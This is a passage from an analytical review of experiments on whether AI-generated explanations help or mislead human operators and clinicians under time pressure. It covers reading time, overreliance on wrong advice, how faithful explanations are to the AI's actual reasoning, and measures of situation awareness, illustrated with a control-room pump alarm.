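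When the text first appeared, participants paused for 2.3 seconds before their next move, up from 1.7 seconds for the previous move. Reading a sentence of that length takes nearly four seconds at an ordinary speed, so the extra 0.6 seconds allowed only a glance. That may have been enough, since only the ship, the behaviour and the numbers changed from one sentence to the next.

The text may have failed to help because it described something people could already see. Once they had picked the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, with or without the text. Patton and colleagues also suggest that keeping track of six moving ships left little attention for reading. Each round had a limit of 35 moves but no deadline. The result is therefore evidence about reading while busy, as operators must in an alarm flood, but not about reading under a deadline.

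In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident how little people read. Their online participants predicted which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. To catch inattentive participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the AI's explanations to choose the wrong answer. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed or ignored the instruction.

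That figure overstates the problem. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case of the set, and the AI's suggestion matched the first answer of everyone who saw it, so they had little reason to keep reading. Someone who did read the instruction might also have refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. The participants weren't careless overall, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% alone to 72.3% with the AI.

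People had no deadline, yet in 45% of all cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. They spent about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Adding a written explanation to the suggestion made them take about four times as long.

An operator who already suspects the strainer would probably skip an explanation that gives the strainer as the cause, and so lose almost no time. That weakens the argument that explanations waste time in every emergency. But if the operator and the AI are both wrong in the same way, and the explanation's second sentence contains a clue to the mistake, the operator will likely not read it. Operators spend reading time mainly on alerts where they disagree with the AI, which are also the ones where a few seconds to check a gauge matter most.

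Reading more did not always improve judgement. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who saw written explanations switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases when it was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases when it was wrong and they were right. People with experience switched in 51.1% and 36.9% of cases respectively, so they were more sceptical and somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Spillner and colleagues looked for these patterns post hoc, and the subgroups are small.

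### Language models in timed tasks

Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tracked people's eyes while they used a language model to help guard a simulated site. The ten participants, employees of the simulation company CAE with no military experience, used a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard and other units. Either five threats arrived one after another over ten minutes, or 14 arrived and could overlap. In half the sessions, an assistant built on OpenAI's models recommended the next step in text, usually within about ten seconds of a change in the situation, and gave its reasons if asked.

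| | 5 threats, no assistant | 5 threats, assistant | 14 threats, no assistant | 14 threats, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42% | 41% |
| Seconds before investigation | 41 | 48 | 73 | 73 |
| Seconds looking at the simulation | 363 | 269 | 386 | 312 |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 39 | 51 | 66 | 71 |

With 14 threats, people investigated about two fewer with the assistant than without it, a drop too large to attribute to chance even with ten participants. Price and colleagues conclude that performance was comparable with and without the assistant, which is true of the number of threats resolved but plays down the drop in investigations. The equal response times are consistent with that drop because threats that nobody investigated have no response time.

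The eye tracking suggests a cause, since participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and correspondingly less on the simulation and the event messages. They also felt more rushed with the assistant. The rise in overall workload could be due to chance.

This is the clearest sign of harm from generated text in a busy task, but it is weak evidence about the effect of giving reasons. Participants asked the assistant about one substantial question per session, so they mostly read recommendations. The study also compared having the assistant with having none. A shorter recommendation, or one displayed beside the threat on the map, might have avoided the loss. The assistant had no information about where anything was on the map, which limited how well it could set priorities, and its answers sometimes included made-up facts. When one participant asked about more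 armed units, it replied that they were available, although there was only one.

Mastrianni and colleagues got a better result with trained professionals. They gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and a limited time to decide whether each child needed a life-saving blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Clinicians worked with no AI, with a display that gathered the patient's information, or with that display and a recommendation. The researchers wrote the AI's output themselves to control how often it was wrong.

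Clinicians made more correct decisions when they saw both the information and the recommendation than when they had no AI. Information alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but it was not measurably worse than the combination. Neither display slowed them down. Because no group saw the recommendation without the information, the experiment cannot show whether adding the information helped.

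Clinicians saw the recommendation at the end of each case, when many had already made up their minds. Some used it to check their decision, while others thought it lacked nuance or might bias them. Operators responding to a pump alarm would usually see the recommendation at the start, before they had formed a view they could check against it.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, found something similar with uncrewed vehicles. People seemed to study the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one. Perhaps people with a recommendation know what to look for, which would be especially useful when they cannot look at everything.

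Cybersecurity systems commonly send the riskiest alerts to a person and use the AI's confidence or uncertainty to pick them. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose also considering how busy the operator is. Their system is meant for submarine crews who must review an AI's step-by-step reasoning about suspected intrusions. It would estimate how busy the crew is from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it has changed course. In quiet periods, the operator could review a whole chain of reasoning. In busy ones, the operator would see only the riskiest alerts, each reduced to a single highlighted step.

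The proposal fits Price and colleagues' result, but Conklin and colleagues have not tested it and call its main assumption a hypothesis. They also warn that if the AI handles more alerts by itself whenever the crew is busy, operators may get used to approving whatever it does. To prevent this, they would record every hidden alert and require operators to review a sample.

### What nobody has varied together

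None of these experiments tested trained operators reading generated text while varying both the deadline and whether the text gave reasons. Haduong and Smith's design came closest, but their participants were online workers who could barely do the task unaided. Mastrianni and colleagues tested trained operators under a time limit, but had no condition that showed a recommendation without reasons. In the drone-monitoring experiment, participants had only seconds to act, but the messages contained no reasons.

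There is also no evidence about the deadline, if any, below which explanations become harmful. An experiment with two deadlines can show that a benefit shrinks, but finding where it turns into harm requires several, including one too short for reading the text. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision Making* (2025) tests deadlines as short as four seconds for deciding whether to launch a military attack, but it compares AI advice with no advice, so it does not isolate the effect of explanations. For the pump, a useful experiment would give operators the recommendation with and without its 51 words of reasons, at perhaps 10, 20, 40 and 90 seconds, and make the advice wrong often enough to count how many errors operators miss at each deadline.

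## Can operators tell when the AI is wrong?

An operator who has read all 51 words about the blocked strainer still has to decide whether to believe them. If the strainer is clear and the problem is elsewhere, the explanation is useful only if it helps the operator notice the error. In the experiments so far, explanations helped people notice the AI's errors on law-school logic questions, but mostly not on start-up proposals, exam predictions or diagnoses. People may not bother to check, or they may check and find nothing wrong.

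### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to check the AI's advice, though not always consciously. They weigh the effort of checking it, or of doing the task themselves, against how much a right answer matters to them. Accepting the advice takes almost no effort, so people check only when checking is easy or a mistake would be serious. On this account, designers can reduce overreliance because it is not a fixed weakness of human thinking.

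The account also explains why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's argument took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The AI listed the ingredients, but they still had to guess the calories in each and add them up.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. The AI's suggestion was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone were in a pilot. The AI mainly explained its suggestions by highlighting a path from the start to the exit it had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

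- Study 1 varied the size of the maze. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it made them accept fewer.
- Studies 2 and 3 varied how easy the explanation was to check. Easier explanations reduced overreliance more.
- Study 4 varied the payment for a right answer. People accepted fewer wrong exits when they could earn more.
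- Study 5 measured how much money an explanation was worth to people. They valued it more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

The researchers had expected the path to help in medium mazes too, but it did not. Apparently an explanation has to save people a lot of effort before it changes what they do.

The participants were lay people with no deadline, and none of them read text from a language model. A bigger limitation is that the AI's errors were easy to see, because anyone who followed the path reached the wall and needed no knowledge of mazes to recognize the mistake. A large maze is also hard only because it is long, so a highlighted path removes most of the difficulty. A plant fault can be hard to diagnose because the operator does not know what would cause it, which also makes the explanation hard to judge.

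### Thirty seconds at the pump

A deadline can make an easily checked explanation more useful, but it can also leave too little time for the check. If a full diagnosis takes several minutes, an operator with 30 seconds can only check the advice or follow it. This resembles the largest mazes, where an explanation that was easy to check helped most. But a check that takes 40 seconds is useless to that operator, even if the full diagnosis would have taken ten minutes.

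Suppose the operator needs three seconds to read the alarm and the recommendation, and five to start the standby pump. Looking at the suction gauge takes three seconds if it is on the same screen and 15 if the operator has to open another display. The table compares the 51-word explanation with a short reason, "Strainer probably blocked, because suction pressure has fallen".

| | Gauge on the same screen | Gauge on another display |
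|---|---|---|
| 51 words (13 seconds to read) | 24 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 8 words (2 seconds to read) | 13 seconds | 25 seconds |

With these invented times, reading the long explanation leaves no time for the check it is meant to encourage, unless the gauge is already in view. Without time to check, the operator might follow the advice despite having read a good reason to doubt it.

A check that fits in the time available may still not be worth making. Its value is the probability that the AI is wrong, times the probability that the check would reveal the error, times the cost of the error. If a check catches 60% of the AI's errors and a missed error costs $100,000, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $100,000 = $3,000 on average when the AI is wrong once in 20 alerts, and $300 when it is wrong once in 200. If an operator believes that a few seconds' delay would do more damage than the check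 is worth, they are right to skip it.

So operators may stop checking a reliable system for sensible reasons. But they have to guess both numbers, and an average is a poor guide to the one alert where an error is catastrophic. Their behaviour also depends on the stakes they feel themselves. Participants in the maze studies responded to their own pay, whereas much of the harm from a bad decision at a plant falls on other people.

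### Lay people and wrong diagnoses

Two dermatology experiments, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared generated text with other ways of presenting the same right and wrong advice. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes them in detail.

In the first, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier labelled each photograph and gave a confidence figure. Some participants saw only this output, while others also saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the label, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the classifier labelled ten of them correctly.

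AI help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Compared with showing the verdict alone, they raised performance by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, but the resulting increase in the gap between right and wrong advice is. People who saw written explanations followed the AI more often but were no better at telling when to follow it.

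They still had the highest overall accuracy because the AI was usually right, although their lead over the other groups could be due to chance. On these figures, text explanations lead to higher accuracy than the bare verdict when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Most systems a plant would consider should exceed that. But this threshold weighs all errors equally, and calling a melanoma harmless is much worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor.

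Three dermatologists also rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people gained about 9 points more from text than from similar images, and 11 or 12 more than from heat maps. Text didn't have this advantage when the explanations were good. Poor text can still read well, which makes its flaws harder to notice than those of a poor heat map.

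Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the published paper, reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint's figures lean that way. When the AI's advice was right, people gained roughly 10 points more from poor explanations than from good ones, but the analysis does not clearly show that this was more than chance. The researchers also did not control the quality of the explanations. According to the preprint, GPT-4V wrote each one once and the dermatologists rated it afterwards, although Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) calls the poor ones "intentionally low quality". The images that got vague explanations may have been harder ones, where people had more to gain from any help.

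The most useful detail for control rooms is that the text misled people even though GPT-4V rarely described features that were not in the image. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". That was a fair description, and asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so a careful reader who compared the two halves would have confirmed the statement and become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

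A blocked strainer lowers the suction pressure at a pump, but so does a closed valve further upstream. An operator can't tell the two apart by looking at the gauge, although a low reading would make a faulty flow meter unlikely. Checking a reading can expose an error in the AI's advice only if the reading would be different if the advice were wrong.

### Did the physicians resist?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians, who averaged six years' experience, looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed their three most likely diagnoses. Most of the cases came from four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

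Accounts of the results seem to disagree because they make different comparisons. The preprint's abstract compares having AI advice with having none, and says that physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right. Zewe compares advice with and without explanations, and says that physicians did best with the AI's prediction alone.

Physicians' accuracy improved a great deal when the AI's advice was right, and changed by between 0 and 2.1 points when it was wrong, which is no measurable benefit or harm. The share of cases where physicians put the right diagnosis first rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with written explanations. The 95% confidence interval for that 8.1-point gap runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 in favour of the explanations, so the explanations had no measurable benefit over the prediction alone and may have made physicians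 less accurate.

The physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice is harder to interpret than either account suggests. Without AI, they put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have deferred completely without becoming less accurate.

They also made little use of right advice. With AI, they put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time, although the AI was right in 79% of cases. Even if all their right answers came from those cases, they put the AI's right diagnosis first in at most about 42% of them. When all three of their diagnoses counted, they reached about 60%. A group that passes over this much right advice will also avoid some wrong advice, even if it isn't good at telling the two apart.

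Xu and colleagues measure deference more directly, but their measure has the same weakness. They call a person "deferential" if that person got no cases right when the AI was wrong. Physicians saw two or three such cases each. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss all of them, and so count as deferential, about 74% of the time. Lay people saw two such cases each and were right about 70% of the time unaided, so the figure for them is only 9%.

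Physicians got one clear benefit from the text: their confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. This held even when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, however, written explanations made the match worse when the AI was wrong. Operators who know they are unsure can call a colleague or put the plant in a safe state, so a better sense of their own accuracy could prevent harm even if their diagnoses don't improve.

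### Seeing the answer first

Half the participants in both experiments saw the AI's advice before giving any answer, as an operator at the pump would. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, says physicians were least resistant when they saw the advice first, becoming "noticeably more likely to defer".

The evidence for this is thin. Among physicians who had written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's advice first. Adjusting for differences between the groups reduced the gap to 12 points, which could easily be chance. For physicians who saw only the prediction, the order made almost no difference. Among lay people, deference was about 8 points higher on average when the advice came first, which could also be chance. Final accuracy was the same in either order, though people who saw the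 advice first gave their final answers after it had disappeared from the screen.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. That does little harm in a clinic, but a plant could use this order only for slow-moving alarms, when the operator has time to make a first guess.

### Wrong advice and wrong explanations

Right advice can come with false reasons, and wrong advice with true ones. *Fool Me Once?* names the four combinations, which might look like this when the screen says "Start standby pump P-102 and stop P-101":

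| | Explanation accurate | Explanation inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Convincing: the strainer is blocked, and suction pressure has fallen as the text says | Confusing: the strainer is blocked, but the text cites a rise in motor current that never happened |
| Advice wrong | Misleading: suction pressure has fallen, but because of a closed valve upstream of both pumps, so P-102 will run dry too | Revealing: the flow meter is faulty, and the text cites a fall in suction pressure that the gauge does not show |

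An operator who checks the facts will do well in the convincing and revealing cases. In the other two, checking them leads to a worse decision. The operator might reject good advice because of a false detail, or accept bad advice because every detail is true.

The participants were doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. They judged whether an AI's finding, such as pneumonia, was present. Each participant saw 20 cases without an explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with text, and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was correct.

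Averaged over all cases, no form of explanation measurably changed accuracy, but text had opposite effects in different kinds of cases. When the AI was wrong, people given text were 6.2 points less accurate than people given heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than people given both. In the misleading cases, text made people 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. In the confusing cases, the same readiness to agree helped them, and they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps.

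The results for heat maps and the combination were closer to what advocates of explanation would hope for. People did better when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice and worse when it didn't. In the convincing and revealing cases, where explanations should be most useful, the combination beat no explanation by 6.3 points and text alone by 7.1. Even in these cases, text alone was slightly worse than no explanation.

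This is likely because a bad heat map is quick to recognise. If the AI reports a problem in the left lung and the map highlights a shoulder, a doctor can see that something is wrong. When text accompanies the map, the doctor can also compare the two. With text alone, the doctor looks for what the AI described, and people who look for something specific in an ambiguous image may well see it even if it isn't there.

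Decisions also took longer with text. They averaged 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both, so including the heat map with the text added only 0.3 seconds. Participants had no deadline, but the roughly seven extra seconds for text would be nearly a quarter of the time our operator has.

The doctors and students did not notice any of this. They rated text highest on every quality they were asked about, and they thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. If a hospital asked its staff which system to use, they would probably choose text alone or text with heat maps, even though one was much safer than the other in this experiment.

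Research on AI explanations for clinicians often relies on this kind of opinion. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found 33 studies that measured trust, of which 24 reported a positive effect. Only six studies measured safety. Two of them found a positive effect, two found a negative effect, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

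### Whose reasons are they?

An explanation can be accurate without being faithful to the reasons behind the alert. In the dermatology experiments, GPT-4V received the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, with instructions to explain the reason for the diagnosis, but it had no access to how the classifier had reached it. Its reasons could match the classifier's only by coincidence or because both systems used the same features.

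The instructions also limited GPT-4V to listing criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made the text sound more confident. More importantly, GPT-4V had no way to reject a verdict, so it had to justify the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

This limits how much a reader can learn from the quality of the reasons. If a fraction *a* of verdicts are right, and the text is sound for a fraction *s* of right verdicts and *w* of wrong ones, then the chance that a verdict with sound text is right is

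*as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and gives sound explanations for 90% of its correct verdicts. How well operators can use the explanations to tell when it is wrong then depends on how often its wrong verdicts also come with explanations that seem sound.

| | Chance the verdict is right if the text is sound | Chance the verdict is right if the text is weak |
|---|---|---|
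| Sound text for 70% of wrong verdicts | 84% | 57% |
| Sound text for 20% of wrong verdicts | 95% | 33% |

The first row resembles a language model that can find a reasonable argument for almost anything. In that case, a sound explanation raises the chance that the AI is right only from 80% to 84%. So even an expert who judges every explanation perfectly learns little from a sound one, and a reader who becomes much more confident after reading it is making a mistake, even though nothing in it is false.

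A faithful explanation should be better at exposing errors, because a detector's wrong verdicts often rest on bad reasons. If the explanation mentioned an odd valve reading, for example, an operator who knew the valve's position sensor was broken could dismiss the alarm. The text in OCBC's fraud alerts is closer to a faithful explanation than GPT-4V's was.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead the operator if the detector drew the wrong conclusion from a real fall in suction pressure. Asking a language model for evidence against the verdict as well as for it might help, and so might letting it flag a verdict that is hard to support. GPT-4V could do neither in the dermatology experiments.

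### What protects an expert

Xu and colleagues credit the physicians' knowledge for their resistance. In Zewe's article, the lead author says that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. On this view, experts are protected because they have an answer that doesn't depend on the AI's and know what else could produce the same signs.

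Some evidence suggests that people with more expertise defer less. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and physicians were 6.7 points less likely than students to count as deferential. People who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely than those who knew less. But the measure depends heavily on accuracy, so these differences may partly reflect better diagnosticians getting more cases right. Columbia DBMI says that resistance "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", which is too strong. In the preprint's analysis, people with 10 to 20 years' experience were less often deferential than those with one to three, but people with more than 20 years were not measurably different.

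The protection also seems to depend more on experience with the particular problem than on a professional qualification. The doctors in *Fool Me Once?* had medical training and could read a chest X-ray, but text still misled them. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists, working in their own specialty, accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, report that explanations helped dermatologists, who see suspicious moles constantly.

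That is a problem when faults are rare. An experienced operator has probably seen a blocked strainer and knows how quickly the flow drops and what the motor current does. If nobody at the plant has seen the fault before, the operator has no such memory and may have no diagnosis in mind when the explanation appears. The operator is then in much the same position as the lay people looking at moles, because their opinion comes from the explanation that is supposed to help them test it.

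Operators would still have some protection. They know how the plant behaves when it is healthy, and some checks work even for faults they have never seen. For example, if liquid is entering a vessel and none is leaving, the level must be rising, whatever the cause. Xu and colleagues also found that people tended to outperform the AI on cases with atypical symptoms or unexpected features, while the AI did better when the signs were subtle. An operator may notice that a fault is unusual even if an AI trained on common faults labels it as one of them.

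The AI is likely to be wrong most often on rare, unfamiliar faults, and operators are likely to catch the smallest share of its errors there. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 alerts come from familiar faults. The AI is wrong on 5% of those, and operators catch 80% of its errors. On the 100 alerts from unfamiliar faults, the AI is wrong 40% of the time, and operators catch only 25% of its errors. Operators would then miss 9 errors on familiar faults and 30 on unfamiliar ones.

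| | AI errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar alerts | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 unfamiliar alerts | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| **All 1,000** | **85** | **46** | **39** |

Unfamiliar faults cause a tenth of the alerts but more than three quarters of the AI errors that operators miss. A plant that tested explained alerts only on faults its operators knew would find that they caught 80% of the AI's mistakes, when the true figure would be 54%. To measure this, trainers would have to simulate faults the crew had never seen and include a convincing but wrong explanation with some of the alerts.

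## Do operators understand the situation better?

An operator who misses the AI's error when starting the pump may still catch it a minute later. Suppose a closed valve upstream is starving both pumps, so starting P-102 as the AI recommended does not restore the flow. An operator who expected normal suction pressure at P-102 will notice that it is low there too and look for a cause upstream of both pumps, while one who only followed the recommendation may wait for another recommendation.

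The two operators started P-102 equally fast, so a study that measured only their first response would show no difference between them. They differ in situation awareness. Advocates of explained alerts expect explanations to improve awareness, because an operator who has read them knows more about the fault. Sceptics expect operators to read the text instead of watching the plant.

### Three ways to ask

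In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict and blank the displays. The operator answers a few questions, and the simulation resumes. Researchers then compare the answers with the simulator's record of that moment. For the pump, they might ask, "Is suction pressure at P-101 below, within or above its normal range?" To cover understanding and prediction, they would also ask what is causing the low flow and which alarm is likely to come next. The trial with the Loviisa crews used much the same method.

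SAGAT depends on memory, so an operator who knows exactly where to find a reading but has not memorised it gets the question wrong. No plant time passes during the freeze, but it breaks the operator's train of thought. The questions also reveal what the researchers consider important, so an operator who has just answered one about suction pressure may watch that gauge for the rest of the session.

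In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the plant keeps running and the displays stay visible while the operator answers questions. A signal indicates that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when free. The researcher then asks something like "Is the reactor warmer than it was two minutes ago?" and times the reply. A quick, correct reply suggests that the operator already knew the answer or knew where to look. The delay before accepting the question roughly indicates how busy the operator is.

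Operators can usually find the answer on a screen, so most replies will be correct, and most of the information comes from how quickly they reply. But an operator may reply slowly because of a phone call, or quickly because of a lucky guess. Hearing and answering the question also takes time from the task, and eight seconds would be more than a quarter of a 30-second deadline. The question may prompt the operator to check a temperature they would otherwise have ignored.

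The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) waits until the scenario is over. The operator then rates ten aspects of the experience from 1 to 7, answering questions such as "How good was the information you had about the situation?" Three ratings concern the demands of the situation, four the attention the operator could supply, and three the operator's understanding. The usual score is

understanding − (demand − supply)

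Suppose an operator's ratings add up to 12 for understanding, 15 for demand and 18 for supply. The score is 12 − (15 − 18) = 15. If an aid makes the same fault feel less demanding and the demand rating drops to 10, the score rises to 20, although the operator understands no more.

Operators fill in the SART questionnaire after the emergency, so it takes no time during it. But they cannot rate their ignorance of something they never noticed, so an operator who doesn't know that a valve is closed may feel very well informed. Operators also know how the emergency ended when they fill it in, which may affect their ratings. The nuclear crews who reported better awareness when messages gave a cause used this questionnaire.

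### A suggestion box in a formaldehyde plant

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, used both SPAM and SART to test an AI panel. Their simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and has 80 alarms. Of the 48 volunteers, most of them students of chemical engineering, 23 worked without the panel and 25 with it. Both groups had an alarm list and on-screen procedures, and both dealt with three faults:

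- The automatic control of nitrogen flow into the methanol tank fails. The participant has to set the flow by hand before falling pressure makes the tank implode.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow down a pump in the meantime.
- A cooling fault that nobody can fix from the control room sets off an alarm flood. The participant has to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator makes the repair.

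The panel named the fault and its possible consequences and listed what to do. It relied on a probabilistic model of the plant, which looks for readings that do not belong together. For readings A and B, it calculates

log [*P*(A) × *P*(B) / *P*(A and B)]

A positive result means that the two readings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose automatic control is on 90% of the time and nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time. If unrelated, they would coincide 4.5% of the time. If they actually coincide only 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 9, its logarithm is positive, and the model searches for a fault that would make the combination unsurprising.

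The model then predicts the next ten minutes under different actions and picks the one with the best expected outcome. For the first fault, it recommended switching to manual control and setting a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error on the simulator, narrowed the flow to 5.6. The panel showed the same fault the model had used to choose the action, so the explanation, which no language model wrote, was more faithful than GPT-4V's reasons for another program's verdicts.

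| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reaction time, first fault | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Mean reaction time, second fault | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Mean reaction time, alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds (could be chance) |
| SPAM score | higher | lower |
| SART ratings | no measurable difference | no measurable difference |
| Overall NASA-TLX workload | no measurable difference | no measurable difference |

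(Reaction time runs from the start of the fault to the moment the participant switched the affected control to manual. The timings cover 21 people in each group.)

Participants with the panel reacted to the first two faults about three minutes sooner, a very large gain. But the panel could identify a fault before any alarm sounded, so some of the gain probably came from earlier warning. The panel also replaced a long procedure with a few steps. An earlier ordinary alarm with a short instruction and no stated cause might have worked as well.

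The gain was also uneven. With the panel, reaction times to the first fault averaged 107 seconds, with a standard deviation of 131. Since reaction times can't be negative, most people must have been much faster than the average while a few took several minutes. Perhaps those few did not notice the panel or did not want to act on it.

The questionnaire results from Mietkiewicz and colleagues do not support their abstract's claim that the panel can reduce cognitive workload. Of the six NASA-TLX scales, only frustration was clearly lower with the panel. Participants did not rate the work as less mentally demanding, and the average of the six scales did not measurably differ. Smartwatch data from 31 participants showed a lower average heart rate with the panel, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

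### Did the panel reduce awareness?

The most worrying result is that participants with the panel had lower SPAM scores for monitoring the plant and for intervening. They also scored slightly lower on planning, but that difference could be chance. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these participants relied too much on the panel, whereas people who worked through the full procedures took longer but learned more about the situation. In the drone-monitoring experiment, too, alerts that helped people act did not clearly improve their understanding of the scene afterwards.

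However, the two groups did not get the questions at the same time. People with the AI panel answered right after specific actions, while the other groups answered at around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, according to *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), which describes the programme's full dataset.

The timing of the questions could matter a great deal. The first fault began one minute into the scenario, so people without the panel switched to manual control after about 5 minutes 36 seconds on average, shortly before their first question. People with the panel switched after about 2 minutes 47 seconds. If a question followed immediately, they answered it about three minutes earlier than the other group, when they had seen much less of the fault. Anyone asked that early might have scored lower.

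The SPAM scores were also nonstandard. Amazu and colleagues list ratings from 1 to 5 for monitoring, planning and intervention, but no reply times. Without reply times, asking questions while the displays are visible loses its main advantage, because a participant who already knows the answer and one who has to look for it can get the same rating.

Operators' awareness may still have suffered. Those with the panel had good reason to skip the procedures, but they might have learned something by following them. To test this fairly, however, researchers would need to ask both groups the same question at the same point in the fault, regardless of what each group had done by then.

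### One experiment, two conclusions

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the experiment, is inconsistent about situational awareness. In the abstract and conclusion, the researchers report that the AI system increased it, which would contradict the first paper's result. But in their comparison of the two groups and in their discussion, they report lower awareness with the AI.

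Part of the conflict comes from mixing two comparisons, one between people with and without the AI and one among the people who had it. Within the AI group, Abbas and colleagues found that participants who kept closer to the AI's recommended settings scored higher on SPAM, recovered the plant faster and were more likely to find the AI helpful. The AI group as a whole could still score lower on average than the group without it. In invented numbers, people without AI might average 3.6, close followers of the AI 3.3 and the rest of the AI group 2.7.

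The pattern does not show that following the AI made anyone more aware. Participants who already understood the plant well may have been better both at recognising sound advice and at answering the questions.

Participants who rated the AI's suggestions as easier to understand also had higher SPAM scores. But they all saw the same kind of suggestion, so the difference was in the participants, not the text. Abbas and colleagues compared dozens of variables, and none of the correlations they describe as surviving a correction for multiple comparisons involved situation awareness.

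The paper's equation also defines SART as demand minus supply, with no separate term for understanding. For the operator whose demand rating fell from 15 to 10, that score would drop from −3 to −8, whereas the usual score rises from 15 to 20. A lower score on the paper's equation would mean a calmer operator and could count as better awareness. The equation may be a misprint, but the results don't support the abstract either way, because Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no measurable difference on any of the ten ratings.

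The panel seems to have made people faster at simple faults, but its effect on their understanding is unknown. There is somewhat more evidence that it lowered awareness than that it raised it, though the difference in timing could explain this.

Eye tracking provides some evidence that attention shifted. During the critical alarm, participants with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures. Those who reported more industry experience tended to prefer the procedures, but this observation is based on a handful of people whom the researchers selected for comparison. Looking at the suggestions is a problem only if it keeps operators from looking at something they need to see.

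### The flood again

The formaldehyde programme had two more groups, which make it easier to see what the AI added. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 87 of the 92 participants, in four groups of 21 to 23. The first group had basic alarms and paper procedures. The second also had alarms sorted by priority, the third had those alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus the AI panel.

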